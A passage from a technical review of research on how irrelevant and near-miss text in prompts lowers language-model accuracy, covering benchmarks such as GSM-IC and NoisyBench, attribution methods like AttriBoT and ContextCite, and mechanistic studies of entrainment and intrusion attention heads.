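The topic of the sentence mattered most. The model solved 63.1 percent of problems when the sentence was on a topic close to the problem's, and 80.7 percent when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. It solved 68.3 percent when the sentence was about a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem, and 76.6 percent when it was about a stranger.

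The total drop of about 23 points probably overstates the harm. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Some of those successes were surely narrow, so even a harmless change of wording would have turned a few into failures. The gap between the results for on-topic and off-topic sentences is better evidence, because both sets of results come from nearly the same problems.

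A more dramatic result should also be read with care. With the basic prompts, the model solved at most 18 percent of the problems consistently, that is, whichever sentence Shi and colleagues added. But the sample has an average of 40 versions of each problem, so even a model that solved each version 95 percent of the time, independently, would solve all 40 for only 13 percent of the problems.

Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4 to 88.1 percent, and telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised it to 77.8 percent.

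### Related text that does not answer the question

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, studied documents rather than arithmetic problems. They first asked a model a factual question without any documents, such as which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born in (New York), and recorded its answer. Then they added one text that did not answer the question and checked whether the model's answer changed.

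The texts were unrelated, partly related or related. For Erving, the unrelated text was about a man named Bonaparte who lived in Baltimore. The partly related text joined a real paragraph about Erving to one about Baltimore. For the related text, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a passage connecting the two without mentioning a birthplace, for example by describing a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore.

The model then chose between its earlier answer, the wrong answer (Baltimore) and "I'm not sure". The table gives the percentage of questions in the PopQA dataset on which it chose one of the last two.

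| Model | Unrelated text: wrong answer | Unrelated text: not sure | Related text: wrong answer | Related text: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 72.3 | 22.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 74.2 | 10.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 5.6 | 83.5 | 0.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that related text misleads models more than unrelated text does, and the wrong-answer rates support this for all four models. But if the goal is a correct answer, a "not sure" response is also a failure. If the wrong-answer and "not sure" columns are shares of the same questions, as they seem to be, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up its earlier answer on 77.8 percent of questions after reading unrelated text and on only 50.8 percent after reading related text. Gemini Pro shows the same reversal. Related text therefore causes more wrong answers, while unrelated text can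 cause more refusals, and a team needs to decide which it minds more before ranking the two kinds of text by harm.

The harm shrank when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the model's earlier answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of wrong answers fell from 22.5 to 1.7 percent with one related text and one supporting passage, and was 5.5 percent with three related texts and one supporting passage. Llama2-7B's rate fell from 83.5 to 11.8 percent in the first case and was 42.4 percent in the second. The multiple-choice format inflated these rates by offering the wrong answer as an option. When the models wrote their answers freely, the rates with three related texts and one supporting passage fell from 5.5 to 2.7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 42.4 to 14.1 percent for Llama2-7B.

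Wu and colleagues also tried the instruction that had helped with arithmetic. In a prompt with five distractors and two useful passages, it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of wrong answers only from 6.1 to 5.7 percent. Asking the model to think step by step raised the rate to 10.1 percent, because the model reasoned from the misleading text to a wrong conclusion.

### Random documents that seemed to help

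Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that highly ranked documents without the answer lowered accuracy but, surprisingly, adding random documents raised it by up to 35 percent. If this were generally true, developers should pad their prompts with unrelated text, and a filter that removed the lowest-ranked documents would remove the wrong ones.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the original results, then repeated the experiment with current models, prompts and output settings. Accuracy rose substantially in every configuration, and the advantage of random documents disappeared. The paper attributes the original effect to a combination of prompt wording, restrictions on how the model wrote its answer, and the scoring method. For example, if a program cuts off every answer after a few words and searches what is left for the reference answer, anything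 that makes the model answer more briefly will raise the score, even if it gives the model no useful information.

Random documents also had little effect in other tests. In MUDDLE, which uses long PDF documents, adding them changed scores by between +0.4 and −3.7 points. The larger models that Levy and colleagues tested did improve when given more random paragraphs, so the original finding may not be entirely an artifact. But there is no good reason to add random text on purpose.

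### NoisyBench

The largest falls come from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, who released a benchmark called NoisyBench in January 2026. They ran seven models on 11 existing datasets:

- three sets of questions about documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique)
- three reasoning tests, covering logic puzzles, competition mathematics and graduate-level science
- three tests of a model's conduct, including BBQ, which checks whether answers follow social stereotypes
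- two tests from TauBench, in which the model uses tools to serve the customers of a shop and an airline

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: with no distractor, with 100 random documents, with 20 unrelated chat conversations, and with near-miss text made for the task. The table gives the average score in each condition for Gemini-2.5-Pro and for the weakest model, a small Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The published averages are harmonic means. The arithmetic means are calculated here from the same 11 scores.

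| Condition | Gemini-2.5-Pro, published | Gemini-2.5-Pro, ordinary | Small Llama, published | Small Llama, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 77.8 | 80.2 | 32.4 | 48.5 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 | 11.6 | 36.2 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 67.3 | 23.0 | 37.2 |
| Near-miss text | 48.0 | 57.0 | 6.3 | 26.8 |

Near-miss text produced the lowest average for all seven models. Random chats harmed Gemini-2.5-Pro more than random documents did, but harmed DeepSeek-R1 less.

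#### How far to believe the size of the falls

Lee, Jo and colleagues report that near-miss text lowered models' average scores by up to 80 percent. The largest fall was the small Llama's, from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which a single score near zero lowers sharply. The harmonic mean of 80 and 1 is about 2, whereas their ordinary average is 40.5. The small Llama's score on the shop test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and if it had stayed at 10.2, the model's average with near-miss text would have been 18.6. With ordinary averages, the small Llama's fall is 45 percent instead of 80, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is 29 percent instead of 38.

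The scoring also hides some harm. For most of the datasets, a question counts as solved if at least one of several attempts, often eight, is correct. With eight attempts, a question that a model answers correctly half the time has a more than 99 percent chance of counting as solved. Distractors that made a model less reliable, but still able to answer correctly some of the time, would therefore barely lower its score.

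One of the paper's main claims is that random distractors are enough to undermine a model's good conduct. It cites falls on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but the results table lists both low scores under near-miss documents. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Random text did cause large falls elsewhere, such as gpt-oss-120b's drop from 84.7 to 49.5 on a test of survival instinct, so the claim has some support, but less than the paper implies.

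Even by ordinary averages, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 23 points to near-miss text, while no model in MUDDLE lost more than about 6 points to near-miss documents. Part of the difference is that Gemini-2.5-Pro itself wrote the near-miss text for eight of the 11 datasets, from a prompt that included the question, the correct answer and instructions to make the text look helpful. Real documents are rarely tailored to a question in this way, and MUDDLE's near-misses were reports and manuals that people had written for other purposes.

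That can't be the whole explanation, because the near-miss passages for the three document datasets came from the original benchmarks. On these datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA. MultihopRAG and Musique require a model to combine facts from several passages, so one wrong passage can make the whole answer wrong. In MUDDLE, each answer is in a single document that is always in the prompt.

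The results also vary for reasons other than the type of distractor. DeepSeek-R1 lost 6.7 points on MultihopRAG, while Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51. Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG with near-miss text in the main results but 61.0 in the same condition in the baseline for the training experiments, although the appendix describes only one version of the model. A team that retrieves ordinary documents for single-fact questions will probably see losses closer to MUDDLE's, and a team whose questions need several documents has more reason to worry.

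Of the studies covered here, NoisyBench also comes closest to checking GSM-IC's result on modern models. Its competition mathematics problems are much harder than GSM-IC's, but near-miss text lowered scores only modestly for gpt-oss-120b (93.0 to 90.0) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (87.7 to 83.2). DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4, so some modern models still have the weakness.

#### Agents and longer reasoning

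Lee, Jo and colleagues gave the models a search tool and a calculator and let them work in several steps. Without distractors, these agents did better than the plain models, but they did worse in all three noisy conditions. They suggest that an agent treats whatever its tools return as reliable, carries a wrong partial conclusion into later steps, and then bases new searches on it, which adds more irrelevant text. The experiment didn't test these causes separately.

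They also sorted the distractors into five groups by how closely their embeddings matched the question. The closer the match, the lower the accuracy and the more text the models wrote while reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models probably wrote more because they were working through plausible but useless information.

Lee, Jo and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse when distractors are present. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't control the amount of reasoning. A confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer.

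#### Remedies that failed and one that helped

The same paper tried several remedies on three smaller models. The table gives the published averages with near-miss text.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Small Llama | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompt that guides the model to find the relevant text | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Training on worked answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
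| Reinforcement learning, added reward for finding the evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Training on worked answers made the two Qwen models much worse, which Lee, Jo and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it what to write, worked better. In the most successful version, called RARE, the model also had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model checked this against the correct source. Without this check, the model could be rewarded for an answer it had guessed or remembered.

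The paper reports a 306 percent improvement for the small Llama, but this comes largely from the shop score rising from 0.8 to 7.2, and with ordinary averages the improvement is 58 percent. For Qwen3-30B, the 2.8-point gain is smaller than the unexplained 6.6-point difference between its two baselines.

Lee, Jo and colleagues also tested three systems in which a language model rewrites or reorganizes the prompt, but none helped noticeably. The systems often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information that the task needed, as any filter can.

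### Removing one document at a time

Knowing which kinds of document tend to do harm doesn't identify the one that spoiled a particular answer. The direct way to find it is to remove each document in turn and record how the answer's probability changes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of document i as

score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without document i)

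where Q is the question, C is the full set of documents, R is an answer, and p is the probability that the model writes R. The model doesn't have to write anything new. It reads each version of the prompt followed by the answer, and the developer multiplies together the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer less likely.

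Liu and colleagues score the answer the model gave, because they want to know where it came from. Someone looking for a harmful document should also score the target answer. Suppose a prompt contains four documents and asks where Julius Erving was born, and the model wrongly answers "Baltimore". With all four documents, the model gives the target answer, "New York", a probability of 0.30 and "Baltimore" a probability of 0.60. The other numbers in this invented example are as follows, using natural logarithms.

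| Document removed | p(New York) | Score for New York | p(Baltimore) | Score for Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erving's biography | 0.08 | +1.32 | 0.78 | −0.26 |
| Article on a game in Baltimore | 0.72 | −0.88 | 0.18 | +1.20 |
| Article on Bonaparte of Baltimore | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.57 | +0.05 |
| Introduction to Baltimore | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.59 | +0.02 |

The article on the game is the harmful one. Removing it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.72, and the score for New York is log(0.30/0.72), or −0.88. The biography is essential, since removing it cuts that probability to 0.08. The other two documents have little effect, so removing them would save tokens without changing the answer.

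Removing one document at a time can miss harmful documents that overlap. If two documents both connect Erving to Baltimore, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may score near zero although together they cause the error. Grouping near-duplicates and removing each group together can catch these cases. Where a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a developer can run each version of the prompt, say, 20 times and count the right answers, but this costs more and gives rougher numbers.

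One harmful document is a poor basis for a filtering rule. But if the method identifies the same source or type of document, such as old versions of a manual, in many failed questions, the team can write a filter for it.

### Cheaper approximations

Leave-one-out takes one reading of the prompt for each document, plus one for the full prompt. This means 21 readings for 20 documents, which is fine for studying a few failures and expensive for thousands of questions or for scoring every sentence. AttriBoT cuts the cost in three ways:

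- **Reusing earlier work.** When the tenth document is missing, the model's calculations for the first nine are the same as before, so the program can store and reuse them. This saves about half of the computation in theory, and made the process 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Testing groups first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few that matter, and only then tests the sentences within them. On a set of Wikipedia questions, the score of a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
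- **Using a smaller model.** A model from the same family with 8 billion parameters gave scores that had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. With 1 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.

Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, but they also make it less accurate. A sensible compromise is to have the small model discard most of the text and the large one score the rest. The ten pieces of text that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85 percent of those that strongly influenced the large model.

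In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) repeatedly remove a random subset of the sentences, about half of them each time, and record the probability of the original answer. They then fit a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logarithmic scale, based on which sentences were present. Each sentence's score is its weight in the fitted model.

The method needs few model runs because most sentences have no effect on the answer, and the fitting procedure favors solutions in which most weights are zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs with randomly chosen sentences removed were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. Two sentences were responsible for nearly all of the answer.

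ContextCite can also be used as a filter. The model answers once with the full context, then again with only the sentences that scored highest. On questions that need several Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama-3-8B's F1 rose by 3.1 percent with the top four sentences but fell by 1.3 percent with only the top one. On a second dataset, the best gain was 1.3 percent, with the top 32 sentences.

These gains are small, possibly because the scores identify the sentences that led to the first answer, whether or not that answer was right. If a near-miss caused the error, it will score high and survive the filter. The same property makes the method good at finding the text that caused a bad answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95 percent of the time.

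### A score for how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score each passage by itself. Their prompt contains the question and one passage that lacks the answer, and it tells the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is

distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A passage that the model correctly rejects 95 percent of the time scores 0.05, and one that it rejects 10 percent of the time scores 0.9. The score can be calculated by running the model once on a short prompt.

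Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the score predicts harm by putting a distracting passage next to the correct one. They compared weak distractors, with scores below 0.2, and hard ones, with scores above 0.8, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. For five of the seven models, the table gives accuracy with the correct passage alone and the percentage points lost when a distractor was added.

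| Model | Right passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding one hard distractor lowered every model's score by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even when the prompt also contained the right passage. The largest Llama's score fell about as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so using a bigger model does not reliably protect against distractors.

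The study also found that the most distracting passages, on average, were real search results, specifically the highest-ranked passage that lacked the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages of four other types. Those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer ("may have been") or while denying it ("it is a common misconception that") distracted the model more than those that only discussed a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln.

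Harmful passages are hard to filter out because a passage that a search engine wrongly ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model. Among passages without the answer, those ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker made the ones in the top five even more distracting. A reranker can still improve the output because it also brings more passages with the answer to the top.

The score can't replace the reranker, because a passage that contains the answer also makes the model respond and so gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues could separate harmful passages from useful ones only because they had the correct answers and excluded every passage that contained or implied them. The score is therefore useful for studying a collection and building test sets, but not for filtering passages for live questions.

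How distracting a passage is also depends somewhat on the model. Rank correlations between different models' scores ran from 0.47 to 0.76. Amiraz and colleagues take this as a sign that being distracting is a property of the passage. But in one of their examples, a passage calling it a misconception that a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 with two small models and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B. A team that measures distraction with a small model may therefore remove passages that would not have distracted a larger one.

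### Training a model to resist distractors

If some near-misses will always get through, the model can also be trained on them. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. They made three versions of the training data, using ordinary search results, reranked results, and the most distracting passages they could find. In the third version, the right passage was missing for half of the questions.

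Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same kind of questions was 40.3 percent without training, 46.9 percent after training with ordinary search results, and 49.4 percent after training with hard distractors. Most of the extra benefit from hard distractors came on prompts without the right passage, where the model has to ignore the documents and answer from memory. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 12.8 percent to 21.0 percent with ordinary results and 32.0 percent with hard distractors. Training with hard distractors had taught the model to rely less on its documents, so when the right passage was present, its accuracy was slightly lower than after training with ordinary results (59.8 against 62.4 percent).

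A third of the test prompts contained passages chosen in the same way as the hard training data, which favors the version trained on that data. However, the gains on prompts without the right passage held for every way of choosing passages and carried over to three other question sets.

These results seem to contradict NoisyBench, where training on worked answers mostly did harm. The likely reason is that Amiraz and colleagues trained and tested on short factual questions, while Lee, Jo and colleagues trained models that reason at length and tested them on tasks ranging from mathematics to customer service. Training on distractors appears safer for a model used for one narrow task.

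Training can also make a model rely too heavily on whatever text it receives. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model that the company trained from scratch, describes this as a side effect of teaching the model to use long documents. The training used artificial questions whose answers were always in the documents, and it improved the model's scores on standard long-context tests.

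Yandex measured this by asking factual questions with and without documents that lacked the answer. Adding the documents lowered scores by 30 to 40 percent. After the company added questions with irrelevant documents to the training data, the drop was only 10 percent. These are relative figures, so a model that scored 60 without documents would have scored 36 to 42 with them before the change and 54 after it.

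The test was harsh. Four worked examples came before each question, and in the version with documents, every example's documents contained its answer, while those for the question itself did not. Irrelevant documents would probably do less harm in an ordinary prompt, although a long conversation in which several searches succeed and the next one fails is similar. Even after the extra training, the model did better with no documents than with irrelevant ones, so when a search finds nothing useful, it is better to pass on an empty result than the closest matches.

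## Why irrelevant text pulls an answer off course

Irrelevant text can lower the probability of the right answer in two ways. It makes other words more probable, especially the words it contains, and it reduces how much the model's components raise the probability of the right word. Researchers have shown both effects by switching components off or replacing their output, mostly in models with around 7 billion parameters. Most of the evidence for larger models is correlational.

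### From a prompt to a probability

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. For example, the prompt "The capital of Germany is" has five tokens if each word counts as one.

The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal state. A stack of layers then revises these states. Llama-3.1-8B, which most of the studies below use, has 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Small networks then update each token's state separately, adding facts the model learned in training, such as facts about Germany.

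At the last token, "is", an attention head computes a match value for every token in the prompt. To turn these values into weights, it raises *e* to the power of each one and divides by the total, so the weights always sum to one. The head then writes a weighted sum into the state of the last token:

head's output = sum over all tokens of (token's weight × information the head extracts from that token)

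Because attention weights sum to one, adding text reduces the weight on the text already there. Suppose a head's match values are 2 for "Germany", 1 for "capital", 1 for a marker that opens every prompt, and negligible for the rest. "Germany" then has a weight of 0.58. If someone puts "Computers are useful." in front and "Computers" has a match value of 1, the weight of "Germany" falls to 0.48, although its match value is still 2.

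The same thing happens in real models. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) found that when models answered questions about images, adding retrieved text lowered their attention weights on the image by 12.1 to 41.1 percent. This doesn't show that the lost weight caused any particular error, because an attention head can give a token a large weight and extract almost nothing from it.

After the last layer, the model compares the state of the final token with every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a number called a logit. The probability of a word is

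p(word) = *e*^logit(word) / sum of *e*^logit over all words

The denominator includes every other candidate, so a word's probability can fall while its logit stays the same. Suppose the model's vocabulary had only three words, with the invented logits below.

| Situation | Logits (Berlin, Munich, Computers) | p(Berlin) | p(Munich) | p(Computers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5, 3, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
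| Logit of "Computers" rises by 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1 | 3.9, 3, 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Both | 3.9, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Either change alone leaves "Berlin" well ahead, but the two together put "Computers" first. Both kinds of change occur in real models, and different attention heads seem to cause each one.

### Words gain probability by being in the prompt

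Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a word becomes more probable as an answer simply because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They put one short text before each of several simple factual questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside. The text was a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion").

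In all five models tested, the word from the added text became more likely, even when it was random. Its probability typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it started between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, so even a hundredfold rise left it at 10 percent or less. On questions about capital cities, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the added word about 1,757th among its candidates before the text was added and 37th or 38th afterward, while the right answer stayed first throughout. Entrainment alone therefore seldom overturns an answer the model is sure of. It matters more when the model is unsure or when the added word was already a plausible answer, as words from near-miss documents often are.

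Related text sometimes helped even when it didn't contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but when a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, its top candidates were words for Spanish. The added sentence showed what kind of answer to give. A filter that keeps only documents containing the answer would remove it, and that loss matters most when there are few documents.

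False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When placed before a question about Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that the copying doesn't require meaningful text, but that meaning affects its strength.

#### Whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whether a whole sentence also becomes more probable when it appears in the prompt. Liu and Chu put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how probable the first sentence became as a reply. Across the six models they examined most closely, the log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. For a six-token sentence, this multiplies to a factor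 of about 180,000, though the starting probability is again tiny.

Liu and Chu also tested opinions by putting a sentence on a different subject, such as preferring neighbors who share one's customs, before a question such as how important family is. When a model's own answer had supported a position, it kept that position in 82 percent of cases after a supporting opinion on the other subject and in 73 percent after an opposing one. Embedding similarity, which they used to judge positions, is a rough measure, so the nine-point gap is more informative than either figure alone.

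#### Larger models

Larger models can be better at resisting false statements in a prompt but more prone to copying irrelevant words from it. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven models of one family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a false answer, the logit of that answer rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. When the prompt contained a random word, that word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. A second family of models showed both trends.

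Liu and Chu tested newer model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and got a different result for whole sentences about facts. True sentences gained less as models grew, while false ones gained slightly more. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither included a model close in size to today's leading ones, so there is no safe way to extrapolate to those.

The scaling study suggests that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting text that conflicts with their training. This explanation fits the study's trends, but the study did not test it by changing anything inside the models.

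### Switching heads off

Changing the prompt is an experiment, so there is little doubt that the added text causes the shift in probability. Identifying which part of the model produces the effect is harder. Researchers can look for attention heads that are active when the effect occurs, but this shows only a correlation. To test whether those heads cause the effect, they can switch them off and see whether it disappears.

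Niu and colleagues used a program to search for a small set of attention heads that, when their outputs were set to zero, most increased the right answer's logit relative to the added word's. For questions about capital cities, the search picked 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

| Condition | Right answer's logit minus added word's logit |
|---|---|
| No added text | 10.76 |
| Added text | 7.69 |
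| Added text, 36 heads off | 13.20 |

With those heads switched off, the added word fell back to an average rank of about 1,290, and the model still did almost as well on other tasks, such as translation and spelling correction. But the gap was wider than it had been with no added text, so the heads were doing something besides responding to that text, and switching them off does not have the same effect as deleting it.

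The search found a different set of 30 to 110 attention heads for each of 15 types of fact. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to particular types of fact. This would make the finding hard to use, because real prompts mix many types.

#### A shared core

Zheng and Shi (2026) revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They ran a similar search on 19 types of relation, including countries and capitals, animals and their classes, and parts and wholes. Each test put a true parallel fact before the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They then switched off 80 heads at a time and calculated how much of the gap lost to the added fact came back, where 1 means all of it.

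A search over all 19 relations together found 80 shared heads, which scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. Of these heads, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation search. On average, a single-relation set had about 33 heads in common with the shared set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely picked scored only 0.08.

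A set of heads found on one type of fact worked best on that type, less well on similar types and least well on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that there is a shared core with smaller specialized additions. Switching off the shared heads did less damage to ordinary factual recall than switching off the specialized sets. Their scores cover only the 75.5 percent of test cases in which the added fact had done clear harm, so they don't measure how well the remedy works across all cases.

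Liu and Chu also found shared heads, about 2 to 4 percent of each model's total. Switching these off only reduced sentence entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off sets fitted to each relation reduced it to 0.05. The difference from Zheng and Shi's result may come from the number of heads. Liu and Chu's range is 20 to 41 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Zheng and Shi's shared set scored 0.21 with 20 heads, 0.72 with 40 and 1.46 with 80.

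#### Removing the copying does not restore the answer

The same experiments by Liu and Chu suggest that entrainment is only part of the problem. Their models answered 77.5 percent of the factual questions correctly with no added text and 60.7 percent after a true but irrelevant sentence. Switching off the relation-specific heads removed nearly all of the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1 percent. Switching off the shared heads removed about half of the entrainment but raised accuracy more, to 64.5 percent.

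Removing copying should have recovered most of the 17 lost points if copying were the only cause, but it did not. Part of the shortfall comes from the removal itself, which lowered accuracy even without any added text, by 6.8 points for the relation-specific sets and 2.3 for the shared set. This doesn't explain the whole shortfall, so something other than copying must also be lowering accuracy.

### Answers that the prompt never mentioned

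Irrelevant text can also lead a model to a wrong answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put the sentence "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before a prompt about the original language of a film called *A Secret*. Llama-3-8B answered "French" without the Honda sentence and "Japanese" with it.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model combining two pieces of information. The question calls for a language, and the irrelevant sentence mentions a country, Japan. To see how common this is, they labeled 500 candidate answers that had entered a model's top three only after it read irrelevant text. Of these, 71 percent were the right kind of answer for the question and also drew on an identifiable feature of the irrelevant text.

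Some attention heads carry information from the question to the answer, and others carry it from the added text. Blocking attention in key heads of the second group could turn "Japanese" back into "French", which is causal evidence that the two routes compete. The 71 percent figure describes outputs and could be compatible with other mechanisms.

Irrelevant text can change many more answers than the drop in average accuracy suggests. Over 39 sets of factual prompts, adding it lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 47.2 to 43.1 percent but changed 38.3 percent of the answers, often from one wrong answer to another. A team whose users notice when answers vary may want to count changed answers as well as wrong ones.

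### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

The remaining possibility is that unrelated text lowers the right answer's own logit, as in the third row of the three-word example. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this happens. They measure how each of the five classes of context changes the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". The last column, calculated for this report, gives the factor by which the odds of "Berlin" would change if every other word's logit stayed the same.

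| Text before the question | Class | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Golden | +4.8 | 122 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Counterfactual | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant, short | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 | 0.10 |
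| Calculator. | Random | −0.2 | 0.82 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the probability of "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich does, though the false claim also makes "Munich" more probable. The sentence about Paris makes "Berlin" more probable, just as related text helped in the Argentina example.

These figures are for one question, and the average effects over many questions are smaller. On average, an unrelated fact lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 in Mistral-7B, 0.53 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.38 in GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lowered it in all five models, by 0.48 to 1.88. Golden text raised it by only 0.5 to 1.0, compared with 4.8 for the single question.

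The harm stopped growing once the irrelevant text reached around 50 tokens, and it was about the same whether the text came before the question, after it or in the middle. Removing an irrelevant document completely would therefore reduce this kind of harm, but cutting it from 300 tokens to 50 would do little.

#### What survives and what doesn't

Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect through the model and found that the sentence about computers left the facts that the small networks attach to the word "Germany" effectively unchanged. However, the networks also attached associations to "Computers", and some attention heads copied those associations to the last token.

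Attention heads that search the text for an answer gave unrelated material a total weight of about 0.01, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 for a correct answer in a sentence about the capital. However, they also gave considerable weight to any word of the right type, such as "Madrid", even outside a sentence about capitals. This may be one reason why near-miss documents, which contain many such words, do more harm than random ones.

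The next step was to replace the output of all the heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last token, with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41 to 90 percent of the lost logit in four of the five models. In Qwen, it restored nothing when the irrelevant text was an unrelated paragraph. Stopping the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text alone raised the logit by at most 0.17. So most of the damage at this stage comes from changes in how the heads process the rest of the prompt.

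Replacing the output does not work as a remedy, because it also removed 33 to 87 percent of the benefit of golden text.

#### Intrusion heads

To find the responsible heads more precisely, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

intrusion score = average over test prompts of (weight on irrelevant text) × (loss of direct support for the right answer)

A head's score is the total attention weight it gives to the irrelevant text, multiplied by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit when that text is present. If the contribution doesn't drop, the score is zero. For example, a head that puts a weight of 0.4 on the irrelevant text and whose contribution to the right answer, "Berlin", drops from 0.9 to 0.4 scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A head with the same drop but a weight of only 0.02 scores 0.01.

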